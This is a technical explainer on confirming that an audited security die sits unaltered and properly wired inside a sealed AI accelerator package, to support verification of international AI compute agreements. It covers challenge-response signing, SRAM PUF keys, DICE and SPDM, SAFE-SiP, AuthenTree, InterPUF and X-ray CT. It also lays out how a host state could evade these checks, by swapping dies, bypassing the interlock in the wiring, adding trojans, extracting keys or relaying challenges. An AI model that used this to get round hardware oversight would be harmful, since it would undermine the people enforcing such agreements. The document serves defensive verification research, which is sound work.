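# Confirming after assembly that the audited security die is the one inside an AI accelerator package

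## What has to be proved about a sealed package

An AI accelerator is the processor that data centres buy by the thousand to train and run large AI models. If governments agree to limit some of that work, each will want a way to check the others' accelerators, and several researchers have proposed doing it with a second, much smaller chip inside the accelerator itself. That chip, the security die, would have a published design that all parties can audit, and it would make or check claims about how its owner uses the accelerator. It would share a sealed enclosure with the compute die, the large processor whose maker the other side has no particular reason to trust. (A die is a bare piece of silicon with circuits on it. The package is the whole sealed assembly of dies, wiring and any lid.)

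Once the package is sealed, nobody can look at the security die directly, so the parties need other evidence that it is the die the auditors examined, that nobody has altered it, and that the compute die connects to it. Little published work addresses this exact problem. Most of the usable results come from counterfeit detection, failure analysis (finding out why a chip stopped working) and laboratory imaging of single chips. A dense package with many dies is harder to examine than most of what those fields handle.

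Suppose inspectors audit a batch of 10,000 security dies and find nothing wrong. The dies go to a packaging plant, which seals each one in a package with a compute die and its memory. Some months later, the finished accelerators are running in a data centre in another country. The host is the party that holds them, and the inspector is the party that must be convinced they contain the audited dies. The inspector has the audit records for all 10,000 dies but can see only the outside of some packages. Between the audit and this inspection, the dies were shipped, stored, bonded and tested in places where the inspector may never have been.

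How much evidence is needed depends on what the host might do. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, the technical volume of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), treat a state under a verification treaty as a covert adversary. Such a state cheats only if it expects to escape notice, since open defiance would leave nothing to verify. It could still assign hundreds of specialists to the task, and it may have helped design or make the hardware. For verification, Petrie and Aarne ask that tampering with a large number of devices could not go undetected, so tampering does not have to be impossible. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues for much the same standard, by analogy with International Atomic Energy Agency inspections.

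The host also wants to know that the security die in its package is the audited one, because a chip that can block an accelerator's traffic could sabotage the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne discuss states planting backdoors for that purpose.

### Why the security die is separate

The proposal goes back to *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), which placed an open-source "secure processor" between the accelerator chip and the rest of the world, where it could block or encrypt whatever goes in and out. The 2025 report renamed it the guarantee processor. It could be a standalone chiplet (a die made to share a package with others), a block of circuits on another die, or a plug-in device.

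The main reason to keep the guarantee processor apart from the compute die is that this makes it easier to audit. A compute die is huge, proprietary and tuned for speed, and its maker is unlikely to publish the design. A guarantee processor can be small and simple, and its designers can publish the design without giving away trade secrets. Petrie and Aarne think it would be useful if it could recheck the work of one of the 192 processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, about half a percent of that chip's computing power. Different parties could also make the two dies. This matters because untrusted suppliers are a severe difficulty for any scheme that relies on security features built into the AI chip itself, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out. Ansari adds that a single enclosed processor is easier to protect physically than checks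 scattered across the compute die, though it becomes a single point of failure.

If the guarantee processor is on a separate die, someone has to attach it after the compute die is made, and the inspector has to find out whether they did. Putting it on the same mask as the compute circuits (the mask is the stencil from which a factory prints a chip) would avoid this, because every compute die would be made with a guarantee processor already in it. Petrie and Aarne note that a shared mask makes it harder to divert some of the chips before the guarantee processor is added.

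### The package, from top to bottom

AMD's Instinct MI455X, a current accelerator, illustrates what the inspector faces. According to AMD's 2026 white paper on the CDNA 5 architecture, it has 320 billion transistors, and its package holds twelve logic dies and twelve stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), not counting any security die. Eight of the logic dies are for compute, two for internal traffic and cache, and two for input and output.

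The top of the package is either a metal lid or the bare backs of the dies, with a cooler pressed against it. The cooler has to remove a lot of heat. AMD rates the liquid-cooled MI355X at 1,400 watts in its white paper on the preceding CDNA 4 generation. An inspector working from above has to remove the cooler or get past it first.

The dies under the lid sit side by side and, increasingly, on top of each other. In the MI350 series, which includes the MI355X, eight compute dies lie on two input/output dies, according to HotHardware's *AMD Supercharges AI Data Centers With Powerful MI350 GPU*. Hybrid bonding joins the two levels by connecting copper pads on one die directly to copper pads on the other, without solder. AMD lists hybrid-bonded, stacked compute dies for the MI455X as well. The MI350 series also has eight memory stacks of twelve layers each, which puts 96 layers of memory silicon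 around the processors.

All of this rests on the interposer, the thin wiring layer that connects neighbouring dies. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes the compute dies for these accelerators, calls its interposer packaging CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). The MI455X uses a variant, CoWoS-L, in which small silicon bridges carry the densest wiring between dies, so the interposer doesn't have to be one large piece of silicon. Microbumps, which are tiny solder joints, connect the dies to the interposer. The interposer sits on the substrate, a stiff laminated board that spreads the wiring out. An array of much larger solder balls under the substrate joins the package to a circuit board.

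Foundries measure interposers in reticles. A reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once. TSMC (2026) is now producing CoWoS at 5.5 reticles. DIGITIMES gives 858 square millimetres per reticle, so the total is about 4,700 square millimetres, or a square with sides of nearly 69 millimetres. According to DIGITIMES, this size can hold up to twelve stacks of HBM4, the current memory generation. The MI455X has twelve, so it is probably at or near this size. TSMC plans a 14-reticle version for 2028, with around ten large compute dies and 20 memory stacks. It would be equivalent to a square with sides of about 110 millimetres, and inspection methods that work on today's packages may fail at that size.

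The connections are harder to specify. AMD's white paper doesn't give their pitch (the distance from one to the next), the thickness of the layers or the outer size of the package, so an inspector would have to get these figures from the manufacturer or measure them. As a rough guide, microbumps in packages of this kind are a few tens of micrometres apart, hybrid-bonded pads ten micrometres or less, and solder balls about a millimetre. HBM4 has a 2,048-bit interface, so twelve stacks need 24,576 data connections, not counting power, ground or control signals.

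### Where the security die could sit

The obvious place for the security die is on the interposer next to a compute die. Petrie and Aarne also consider building the guarantee circuits into the high-bandwidth memory. Since current products stack dies, the security die could also sit underneath a compute die. If it handles less demanding traffic, a designer might put it on the substrate instead. The material an inspector would have to look through differs a good deal between these locations.

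| Position of the security die | Above it | Below it |
|---|---|---|
| On the interposer, beside a compute die | Thermal material, then the lid or cooler | Microbumps, interposer, substrate, solder balls |
| Under a compute die in a bonded stack | Hybrid bonds and the compute die, then the lid or cooler | Microbumps, interposer, substrate, solder balls |
| At the base of a memory stack | All the memory layers, then the lid or cooler | Microbumps, interposer, substrate, solder balls |
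| On the substrate, away from the interposer | The lid, or nothing | Solder joints, substrate, solder balls |

A die beside the compute die is in the easiest interposer position to inspect from above, but an inspector looking from below would still have to see through the full depth of wiring. A security die five millimetres on a side would have room for about 15,600 microbumps at a pitch of 40 micrometres, and every one that carries the compute die's traffic would matter to the inspection.

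The die's position also depends on which traffic it is supposed to handle. The strongest flexHEG design uses an "interlock", a component that all data and instructions must pass through to reach the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne warn that an interlock must be faster the closer it is to the compute die. The MI455X's memory runs at up to 23.3 terabytes per second, while the links that leave the package carry roughly 4.5 in total: 3.6 to other accelerators, 0.6 to the wider network and about 0.26 to the host's central processor. An interlock on the outward links would thus handle less than a fifth as much traffic as one on the memory. But it would have to cover 36 links to other accelerators as well as the network and processor links, because data could bypass it through any link left out.

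Putting another company's die in an accelerator package is not unusual. In a white paper on its chiplet ecosystem, AMD (2024) offers to integrate dies from outside vendors into its products. In its design, a central "anchor" die manages power and security for the whole package and is the root of trust, the component from which the system's other security checks start. Other dies can contribute identification and attestation (signed statements about what a device is and what software it runs) in cooperation with the anchor. An inspector under an AI agreement would instead want the small foreign die to be the root of trust, and would treat the anchor as part of what needs checking.

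### What the auditors record

To use an audit later, the inspector needs a record to compare with the hardware found in the data centre. This record, the audited reference, consists of design files, images and measurements. For a security die, it would need to include the source code of the circuit design, the layout sent to the factory, the firmware, the intended fuse settings, the die's outline and thickness, and a map of each microbump's function. It would also need entries for each unit, such as a serial number and a public key or some other means of recognising that unit electrically.

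Some of these entries describe every die, and some describe only a few. Auditors can read a serial number from all 10,000 dies in the example, but they have to take a die apart to photograph its circuits, so that die never goes into an accelerator. The photographs are direct evidence only about the dies that were taken apart. For the rest of the batch, the auditors rely on the factory having made all the dies alike.

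Matching the images to the design files is also difficult. Baker and colleagues list among their open research challenges checking whether a scanned hardware layout matches a design in a hardware description language (the code in which engineers write circuits). An audited reference may therefore contain images that nobody has fully matched to the design, even though everybody has read the design. Comparing a later scan with an earlier one avoids this difficulty, but it assumes that the earlier die was good.

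The inspector starts better off than an ordinary buyer of chiplets. In *ToSHI*, a survey of security in multi-die packages, Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues describe a market in which the company assembling the package has neither the layout nor the test patterns of the dies it buys. Only the design house could validate them, and the survey found no independent body that does so. An open design removes that obstacle for the security die, but not for the interposer, the wiring layer that joins it to the compute die. The interposer belongs to the accelerator's maker, who may regard its design as confidential. Vashistha and colleagues treat malicious changes to the interposer as a separate threat from changes to the dies. The interposer might also contain transistors of its own, like the "active" interposers they mention. The reference used for the inspection therefore has to extend beyond the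 security die to the interposer.

### Identity, conformity and connection

The inspector must establish three things: identity, conformity and connection. Identity means that the die in the package is a particular recorded unit, say number 4,127 of the 10,000. Conformity means that the die is built and configured as the auditors found it. Connection means that this die is the one wired to the compute die, in the way the design requires. The three are easy to confuse, and evidence for one may not support another at all.

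Suppose unit 4,127 is in the package with its original serial number and secret key, but someone loaded different firmware after the audit. Identity holds, but conformity fails. Now suppose the factory ran a few more wafers from the same masks than it declared, and one of those dies is in the package. Its circuits, firmware and settings are all correct, so conformity holds, but identity fails because the die is not on the inspector's list. This matters for security because nobody on the inspector's side knows who loaded that die's keys or who kept copies.

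Connection can fail while both of the others hold. Unit 4,127 might sit in the package unaltered, draw power and respond correctly to every query, while the compute die exchanges its data by another route. It might also be in a different package. TrendForce (2026) reports that TSMC's yields on 5.5-reticle CoWoS consistently exceed 98 percent, which still allows for up to 200 rejects in a run of 10,000. Each reject may contain a genuine, recorded security die that belongs to no working accelerator, and the inspector has to know what became of it. The opposite failure is also possible, with all of the compute die's traffic passing through a correctly placed die that is not the audited one.

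Connection is the most awkward of the three claims to prove for an interlock, because the inspector has to establish both that a wire runs from the security die to the compute die and that no other path leads out. On a package with dozens of external links and tens of thousands of internal connections, that means accounting for all of them. If the security die only takes measurements, the inspector has less to establish, namely that the measurements come from the compute die in the same package and are complete enough to support the claim the security die signs.

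### Four ways a package can differ from the record

The kinds of evidence in the later sections differ mainly in what they can catch, so it helps to have the possible discrepancies laid out in advance:

1. A different die. The package contains something other than a recorded unit, perhaps a die of another design or perhaps an unrecorded twin. Another design may differ in ways that are visible at the scale of millimetres, while a twin would not differ visibly at all.
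2. The right die, bypassed in the wiring. The fault lies in the interposer, the microbumps or the substrate, and the security die itself would pass any examination. The features that matter are micrometres across.
3. Changed circuits. The die looks right from outside but contains a hardware trojan, a deliberate and hidden change to its circuits. The change may involve a handful of transistors, with features measured in nanometres.
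4. Changed stored state. The circuits are as designed, but the fuses, keys or firmware are not. A blown fuse leaves a small physical trace, whereas a key or a piece of firmware may exist only as electric charge, with no change of shape for a camera to find.

Substituting a different die violates the identity requirement, bypassing the audited die violates the connection requirement, and altering its circuits or stored state violates the conformity requirement. These attacks can be combined, and a host with a large budget could try several.

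### Five views on what evidence could suffice

Chip makers already rely on electrical challenge-response. The inspector sends the die a fresh random value, and the die returns an answer that only the holder of its secret can compute. AMD supports a standard protocol for this in the MI455X and presents it as a form of supply-chain assurance.

Researchers who image chips with X-rays instead want a picture of the physical structure inside the closed package. They think the inspector should compare the metal in the package with the metal in the audited die, because hardware that is wrong in other respects can still give a correct answer.

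Failure-analysis and counterfeit-detection laboratories use infrared light to look through silicon and ultrasound to find boundaries and air gaps. These methods are attractive because an inspector could examine many packages without destroying them, though the inspector would see less in each.

Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing the open design with physical scans of randomly selected chips. The same reasoning supports teardown of finished accelerators. The inspector would pick packages at random, open them and image the security die layer by layer.

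Petrie and colleagues wanted the supply chain for the secure processors monitored to the satisfaction of all parties. They thought random inspections and other measures could achieve this, but left the details for later. Others would go further and put inspectors in the packaging plant, then keep an unbroken chain of custody from there to the data centre, so that less depends on examining the sealed package.

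## The case for electrical challenge-response

Challenge-response uses wires that the package already has, and the answer comes back in well under a second. Nobody has to drain a cooling loop, take the accelerator out of its server or open anything. Even at one second per package, an inspector could query all 10,000 accelerators in under three hours and do it again the next week. Repetition matters because the host keeps the accelerators for years, and one that passed in March could be moved elsewhere and replaced by June. X-ray and acoustic inspection take a package out of service, and teardown destroys it, so inspectors who rely on those methods will probably check only a sample.

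The records are also small. A public key for a common type of signature takes 32 bytes, so the keys for 10,000 dies fit in about a third of a megabyte. None of the records are secret, so both governments can hold the whole list, and the host can run the same test for its own assurance.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate the feasibility of chip identity verification as "high", meaning that they know of no major technological hurdle, and estimate that it would take one to three years to design and implement. They assume political will on the scale of the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they report low confidence in most of their estimates. They rate secure signing on the chip separately, as only "medium", because it needs some innovation. A challenge-response test depends on secure signing, so the medium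 rating may be the better guide to its feasibility.

They also warn that basic serial numbers would not withstand an adversary. A serial number never changes, so anyone who has read it once can program it into another chip. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists hard-to-spoof chip identifiers among its unsolved problems, with both their security and feasibility in question. Giving every chip an identifier is routine, but whether a state with a good laboratory could copy it is still an open question.

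### One exchange, step by step

Suppose unit 4,127 is on the auditors' test bench. A basic version of the protocol has five steps, each with its own assumptions.

1. The die creates a key pair. It collects random bits from a noise source in its own circuits and computes a private key and a matching public key. Only the public key leaves the die. This assumes that nobody can predict the noise and that the die has no hidden way to export the private key. If a factory machine generates the key and loads it into the die instead, whoever runs the machine can keep a copy.
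2. The auditors record the public key beside the number 4,127. They have to be sure that the key came from the die on the bench, and not from some other device connected to the same tester. Both sides then have to protect the list from later changes.
3. After assembly, the inspector sends a fresh random value, *n*. The inspector must choose it unpredictably and never reuse it. With a value of 256 bits, a host that had stored a trillion old answers would have about one chance in 10^65 of already holding the right one.
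4. The die signs the value. It returns *s* = Sign(*k*, *n* ‖ *m*), where *k* is the private key, *m* is a digest of the firmware that the die is running, and ‖ means that one follows the other. The assumption is that *k* exists nowhere else and that the die won't sign any text the host happens to send it.
5. The inspector checks *s* against the recorded public key. This assumes that nobody can forge the signature mathematically, which is the safest assumption of the five.

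A valid signature shows that some device with access to unit 4,127's private key answered after the inspector sent the challenge. The inspector must also rely on the assumptions about key creation, recording and secrecy to conclude that unit 4,127 itself answered. Most of these assumptions concern what happened at the audit, months before the package was sealed.

### Keys from manufacturing variation

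The private key has to survive a loss of power. A designer can store it in fuses or flash memory, but then it stays in the die even when the die is unpowered in someone else's laboratory. A physical unclonable function (PUF) instead lets the die regenerate the key from small manufacturing variations each time it powers on.

A widely used kind relies on static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory built into most processors. Each SRAM cell holds one bit in a loop of two inverters, circuits that turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. When the power comes on, tiny differences between the transistors determine which of two stable states the loop settles into, and most cells settle into the same state every time. The pattern across thousands of cells differs from chip to chip, even between neighbours on one wafer.

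Some cells are so evenly balanced that their startup values change from one day to the next. Wang, Selimis and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term Continuous Assessment of SRAM PUF and Source of Random Numbers*, measured how often this happens. They switched 16 Arduino boards on and off for two years, about 11 million times each, and compared the first kilobyte of memory with the first reading from the same board. They worked for Intrinsic-ID, which sold SRAM PUFs. Zeinzinger, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems*, tested the effect of temperature on 14 microcontrollers of each of two closely related models. They used the average of 50 readings at 25 °C as the reference.

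| Comparison | Average share of bits that differ |
|---|---|
| Same Arduino board, at the start | 2.49% |
| Same Arduino board, after two years | 2.97% |
| Two different Arduino boards | 46.8% |
| Same microcontroller (F401RE), at 25 °C and 50 °C | 3.87% and 5.35% |
| Same microcontroller (F446RE), at 25 °C and 50 °C | 4.24% and 7.72% |

After two years, about 243 of the 8,192 bits in a kilobyte would differ from the reference on the same Arduino board, compared with more than 3,800 on a different board. The worst single reading in the temperature tests differed by 11.4 percent, or about 930 bits in a kilobyte. According to Wang and colleagues, error-correcting codes can handle differences of up to 25 percent, or 2,048 bits. That limit is well above the noisiest reading from the right chip and well below the readings expected from a wrong one.

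The correction uses helper data, which the die can store openly. Let *r* be the pattern at enrolment (the session in which the auditors first register the die). The die picks a random codeword *c* from an error-correcting code and stores *w* = *r* ⊕ *c*, where ⊕ gives a 1 wherever two bit strings differ. At a later start the pattern is *r* ⊕ *e*, where *e* marks the cells that flipped. Combining this with *w* using ⊕ gives *c* ⊕ *e*, a codeword with a few errors. The decoder removes the errors to recover *c*, and the die computes *w* ⊕ *c* to get *r*. It then hashes *r* into a key, because the raw pattern isn't evenly random. Nearly 63 percent of the bits on the Arduino boards started as 1.

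The correction has to be perfect, since one wrong bit in *r* produces a completely different key. *Secure Authentication in Wireless IoT* (Lehn, Ahr and Schotten, 2026) describes a simpler scheme that takes a majority vote over repeated readings and adds a basic error-correcting code, which keeps the remaining error below one percent. That is enough if the checker accepts an approximate match, but not for a signing key. Synopsys' vendor page *SRAM PUF* claims that as little as a kilobyte of memory can produce a 256-bit key.

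These figures come from small microcontrollers, and a security die beside a 1,400-watt processor would face harsher conditions. Zeinzinger and colleagues found that noise grows with the difference in temperature between enrolment and start-up. Auditors would probably enrol the die on a cool bench, and it might later restart in a package much hotter than 50 °C. A stronger error-correcting code could handle the extra noise, but somebody would first have to measure that noise on the actual die.

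Repeated testing also adds only so much. The SRAM pattern appears only when the memory powers up after losing power completely, and on many microcontrollers an ordinary reset leaves the memory powered. The die therefore rebuilds its key at start-up, keeps it in working memory and answers challenges from there. A weekly challenge to a running accelerator confirms that the key is still present, but it doesn't measure the SRAM pattern again.

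One could skip the key and use the pattern itself for challenge-response, with a memory address as the challenge and its contents as the answer. Engineers rarely do this because, as Imam, Zafar and Munir (2026) explain in *DUFT*, an SRAM has only about a thousand to a billion addresses, few enough for an adversary to copy all their contents. Their design hashes the readings from a secret sequence of addresses, which makes the range of possible challenges much larger. But the verifier needs a private database of expected answers, collected in a completely secure setting. Under a treaty, each government would worry about the other's copy of that database, because anyone holding it could impersonate the dies. A list of public keys doesn't have this problem, and a security die has room for the extra arithmetic that public-key signatures require.

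*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) states that a PUF-derived signing key should be unique to the chip, identical at every start, absent when the power is off, infeasible to clone and destroyed by physical probing. The published error rates are evidence about uniqueness and repeatability, but they don't show whether the PUF resists cloning or probing by a well-equipped opponent. The paper also notes that only systems based on quantum physics are provably unclonable.

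### How standards carry the identity

Data-centre hardware already has standard ways to carry device keys and report on firmware. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a specification from the Trusted Computing Group, ties keys to the code that a device runs. It starts from a secret *U* that is unique to the device, which a PUF could supply. At power-up, fixed code hashes the first piece of replaceable firmware, *F*₁, and derives a new secret from *U* and the hash. It then locks *U* away until the next restart. *F*₁ does the same for the next piece of firmware, and so on up the stack:

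*S*₁ = KDF(*U*, H(*F*₁)),  *S*₂ = KDF(*S*₁, H(*F*₂)), …

Here H is a hash function and KDF is a key-derivation function, which turns secret material into keys. If the host replaces *F*₁, then *S*₁ and everything after it change, and the die can no longer produce signatures under the old firmware's keys. A legitimate update also changes these values, so devices generally keep a long-term identity key that doesn't depend on the firmware and use it to certify the keys that do. The auditors would record the long-term key for unit 4,127 and publish the hashes of the firmware versions they had approved.

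The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), from the industry body DMTF, defines the messages. One device can request another's certificates, send it a random challenge and receive a signed reply. It can also request signed measurements, which are hashes of the firmware and settings. Ordinarily, the certificates form a chain back to the manufacturer, which vouches for the device with its signature. An inspector who doesn't trust the manufacturer would ignore that signature and look up the device's key in the audit list.

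Two open designs implement these ideas in circuits. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started Caliptra, a block for use inside larger chips. The non-profit lowRISC hosts OpenTitan, which exists both as a block and as a standalone chip, so it is closer to what a separate security die would need. Newer versions of Caliptra and SPDM support signatures meant to resist quantum computers, which is useful if inspectors will rely on the same list of keys for a decade. Both governments can read the source code of these designs, but the audit has to establish whether a particular die was made from that code.

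### SAFE-SiP and AuthenTree

*SAFE-SiP* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2025) describes an identity check designed for packages with dies from several companies. Each die contains a circuit that produces a fixed identifying bit string, which the paper calls a signature, though it isn't a digital signature on a challenge. The die masks the string with random bits, a technique called garbling, and then hashes the result. A trusted die from the company that assembles the package compares the outputs with values from the die vendors through multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a result together without showing each other their inputs. If the check succeeds, the package stores the hashes permanently and compares against them at every later start. A die that fails is disabled.

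SAFE-SiP depends on one trusted die to do the checking. *AuthenTree* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2025) removes that dependence by splitting the checking among several of the assembler's dies. These dies first check each other. Each then holds only a share of the secret material, and a set number of them must agree before another die passes. Every session includes a fresh random value, so an old answer can't be reused. If a die fails the check, the system repeats it with different checkers and different routes through the interposer to find out whether the die or the wiring is at fault. AuthenTree also drops the garbling and relies on hashing alone.

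The researchers evaluated both schemes on the same five designs: four general-purpose processors and NVDLA, Nvidia's open-source deep-learning accelerator. The table gives the area and power each scheme adds, with SAFE-SiP at its highest security setting.

| Design | SAFE-SiP area | AuthenTree area | SAFE-SiP power | AuthenTree power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVA6 | 7.92% | 2.02% | 34.08% | 1.83% |
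| NVDLA | 5.05% | 1.33% | 2.37% | 0.13% |
| RISC-V | 2.09% | 0.54% | 7.43% | 0.43% |
| Ariane | 1.91% | 0.49% | 4.67% | 0.26% |
| OR1200 | 1.84% | 0.48% | 4.12% | 0.23% |

The area percentages aren't quite comparable because the papers start from different sizes for the same design (1.27 square millimetres for CVA6 in one and 0.35 in the other), so it is better to compare absolute sizes. SAFE-SiP needs about 0.1 square millimetres and AuthenTree about 0.007. Either would take up less than half a percent of a security die five millimetres on a side.

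Both checks are fast. SAFE-SiP takes up to 192 clock cycles, which would be about two microseconds at 100 megahertz. The paper also mentions a 1 gigahertz clock, but the design's slowest signal path takes 8.5 nanoseconds, too long for that speed. AuthenTree puts its whole check below one microsecond, with hashing taking 96 cycles at 1 gigahertz. All the area and power figures come from design software, before anyone had made a chip.

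An identity check is therefore practical, even in a small die. The papers offer much less evidence on whether one would convince a hostile inspector. Their tampering tests mostly change the inputs or leave one out, then confirm that the output changes a great deal, as it should with any good hash function. Both schemes are designed to defend against counterfeiters, dishonest vendors and factories that copy designs. In both, dies belonging to the company that assembles the package do the checking. Under an AI agreement, the host's government may have authority over that company and, through it, over all of AuthenTree's checking dies. An inspector could use the same protocols, but would need to do the checking from outside the package.

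### How well the answers support each claim

The argument is strongest for establishing identity. If the private key was generated inside unit 4,127 and never left it, a valid answer comes from unit 4,127, and an unrecorded die made from the same masks fails at once. That condition is hard to meet, though, because researchers have extracted secrets from chips in laboratories. Scher and Thiergart point out that a chip with another chip's private key can impersonate it, and they say it is unclear how well Nvidia's H100 protects its key.

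Because each die has its own key, a host that extracts one key can impersonate only that die, and replacing 2,000 dies would take 2,000 successful extractions. Petrie and Aarne ask only that large-scale tampering not go unnoticed. Challenge-response could meet that standard even if individual keys sometimes leak, provided extraction stays slow and expensive. Copying the keys at their source would be far worse, because someone could obtain all 10,000 without touching a die. This could happen if the noise generator has a hidden flaw or if a factory machine loads the keys.

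A die's report of its firmware hash is only as reliable as the start-up code that measures the firmware. Because the auditors published the expected hash, a die with altered start-up code could report that hash while running different firmware. DICE does not prevent this, because the altered code could feed the published hash into the key derivation and obtain the right keys. The inspector therefore needs independent evidence about the start-up code. In many designs that code is fixed in the chip's layout, so auditors can check it when they take a die apart. Even if the start-up code is unaltered, the measurement describes what the die loaded at power-up, and it may not change if an attacker later compromises the running software.

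Challenge-response is weak evidence that a die's circuits are unaltered, since an altered die can keep its key. Suppose the factory adds a trojan to the masks before production. Every die then generates a proper key pair at the audit, the auditors record 10,000 public keys, and all 10,000 dies answer every later challenge correctly. Tashdid and colleagues accept this limit for SAFE-SiP, where a trojan that doesn't change the identifying circuit passes the check and only separate hardware testing could reveal it. AuthenTree puts trojans outside its scope.

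The answers are still useful here. Laboratories can modify the circuits of a finished die, but they work on one die at a time, and modifying thousands would be a large undertaking. Most of the risk of changed circuits therefore lies before the audit. If the audit was sound, a correct answer extends much of its assurance to the sealed package, because it ties the die inside to one that the auditors had on their bench. But challenge-response will miss any trojan that the audit missed, unless the inspector combines the die's self-tests with images of its circuits.

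A correct answer is even weaker evidence about how the die is connected. The host could relay the challenge to a die in another building, and a die in the right package would also answer correctly if it had been bypassed. Techniques such as ChipletQuake are meant to address part of this problem by having a die sense its surroundings through the shared power supply.

*InterPUF* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2026) instead puts the PUF into the interposer, so that the wiring itself has an identity. The circuit sends signals along two routes designed to be identical and records which arrives first. It then speeds up the slower route one switch at a time until its signal arrives first. On an unaltered interposer this takes about the same number of switches everywhere, so a route with a hidden detour or an extra component should stand out. In simulation, the responses were 98 percent repeatable,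 and responses from different interposers differed in about 46 percent of their bits.

InterPUF is some way from use in an accelerator. It needs an interposer with reconfigurable wiring, which Tashdid and colleagues describe as a research topic, since most products have fixed metal connections. They also assume that somebody enrols the interposer under trusted conditions. Comparing routes avoids the need for a known-good interposer, but the controller that makes the comparison is part of the interposer, which comes from the accelerator's maker.

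## The case for X-ray imaging

An inspector can check a die's metal wiring with X-rays instead of relying on its electrical responses. A die with the right key but the wrong wiring would pass an electrical test, but an X-ray image would show the misplaced wires. Anthony Levi, who studies semiconductors at the University of Southern California, and Gabriel Aeppli, an X-ray physicist at the Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI) in Switzerland, have argued for checking chips this way.

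In *The Naked Chip* (2022), Levi and Aeppli describe a project prompted by the worry that nobody can be sure a chip has no kill switch or hardware trojan. The usual way to check is to grind the chip away and photograph each layer with an electron microscope, which destroys the chip. They predict that once more people have access to their X-ray technique, "no flaw, failure, or fiendish trick will be able to hide". In USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* (2024), Levi said that with a stronger X-ray source and a few other upgrades, no real barrier would remain to offering chip imaging as a service.

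*Chip Scan*, by Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues, tests the comparison an inspector would need to make between a chip and its layout file. The researchers took a 3D X-ray image of a chip made with 16-nanometre technology and sliced it digitally along its lowest metal layer. Software turned part of the slice into a map of the wires, and the connections matched the layout file. The researchers then put a fake pattern into a small patch of the file, and the software found the mismatch automatically. They altered the file, not the chip, but a real change to the wiring should produce the same kind of mismatch.

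The audited reference for a security die already includes such a layout file. Matching a scan to the source code is harder, and Baker and colleagues list it as an open problem. But chip designers routinely use software to check a layout against its source code, so the auditors could do that check before manufacturing begins.

### Absorption and computed tomography

An ordinary X-ray image is a shadow cast by the material in the beam's path. A thickness *t* of material transmits a fraction e^(−μ*t*) of the beam, where μ depends on the material and the X-ray energy. Heavy elements generally have a larger μ. At 100 kiloelectronvolts (keV), which industrial machines can readily supply, standard tables give a μ of about 0.43 per centimetre for silicon, 4.1 for copper and 12 for tin, the main ingredient of most solder.

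When an X-ray beam enters a package from above, a copper lid two millimetres thick stops a little over half of it. A silicon die 0.7 millimetres thick stops about 3 percent, and a solder microbump 20 micrometres tall stops almost as much as the die. A copper wire on the die, 0.1 micrometres thick, stops about 0.004 percent. The solder therefore stands out in an X-ray image, while the silicon is faint. An inspector may find it easier to locate a die by the pattern of bumps under it than by its edges.

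A single X-ray image also combines the absorption of everything the beam passed through. In *Physical Assurance for Heterogeneous Integration*, a 2022 review of inspection methods for multi-die packages, Xi, Khan and colleagues conclude that flat X-ray images aren't enough for packages with so many layers. Computed tomography (CT) separates the layers. The machine rotates the object and takes X-ray images from many angles, and a computer uses them to reconstruct the 3D arrangement of material. The resulting grid of voxels (3D pixels) records how strongly the material at each point absorbs X-rays.

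### Flat objects

CT works best on cylindrical objects, which are equally thick from every side, but a package is flat. When a package of thickness *t* is turned by an angle α from face-on, the beam travels *t*/cos α through it (Holler, Odstrčil and colleagues, *LamNI*, 2020). At 60 degrees the path is twice the thickness, and at 80 degrees it is nearly six times. Edge-on, the path is the full width of the package, and the interposer alone is nearly 70 millimetres wide in current 5.5-reticle products.

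Microbumps can block almost all of an X-ray beam that enters the package edge-on and runs along a row of them. Under a compute die 25 millimetres wide, with bumps 20 micrometres wide and spaced 40 micrometres centre to centre, the beam would pass through 625 bumps, or 12.5 millimetres of solder. At 100 keV, about two photons in ten million would come out the other side.

The machine can skip the edge-on views, but those are the ones that show how deep features are. Without them, features smear vertically, and a bump may blend into the wiring above and below it.

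Metal also degrades the remaining views. Laboratory X-ray tubes emit a range of energies, and copper and solder absorb the lower ones first. The rest of the beam then penetrates better than the reconstruction assumes, which produces false dark bands and streaks between pieces of metal. In an accelerator package, hundreds of thousands of bumps lie in nearly the same plane, directly above the interposer wiring, so the streaks would be worst where an inspector would look for a bypass.

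### Field of view and detail

A detector has a fixed number of pixels, so a machine can image a large area coarsely or a small one finely. If a package 100 millimetres wide fills a detector 3,000 pixels across, each voxel is about 33 micrometres wide. With voxels of 0.5 micrometres, the same detector covers only 1.5 millimetres. A feature generally has to span two or three voxels for its shape to be recognisable.

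| Width of the scanned area | Voxel size | What becomes visible |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mm | 33 µm | Die outlines, memory stacks, solder balls, added components |
| 5 mm | 1.7 µm | Individual microbumps |
| 1.5 mm | 0.5 µm | The wider interposer wiring, perhaps the top wiring of a die |
| 0.06 mm | 20 nm | Most of the wiring on a die |

An inspector can move the field of view and stitch the scans together. A security die five millimetres on a side needs 16 scans at 0.5 micrometres, while the whole interposer of a current accelerator needs more than 2,100. At an assumed one hour per scan, the interposer would take 88 days.

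The size of the package also limits how close the X-ray source can be. These machines magnify by placing the source near the object and the detector far away. To get 0.5-micrometre voxels from 75-micrometre detector pixels, the detector has to be 150 times as far from the source as the object is. A package 69 millimetres square needs almost 50 millimetres of clearance to rotate, which puts the detector more than seven metres from the source, where little of the beam reaches each pixel. Smaller pixels or lenses behind the detector's screen help, but the source still has to stay clear of the rotating package.

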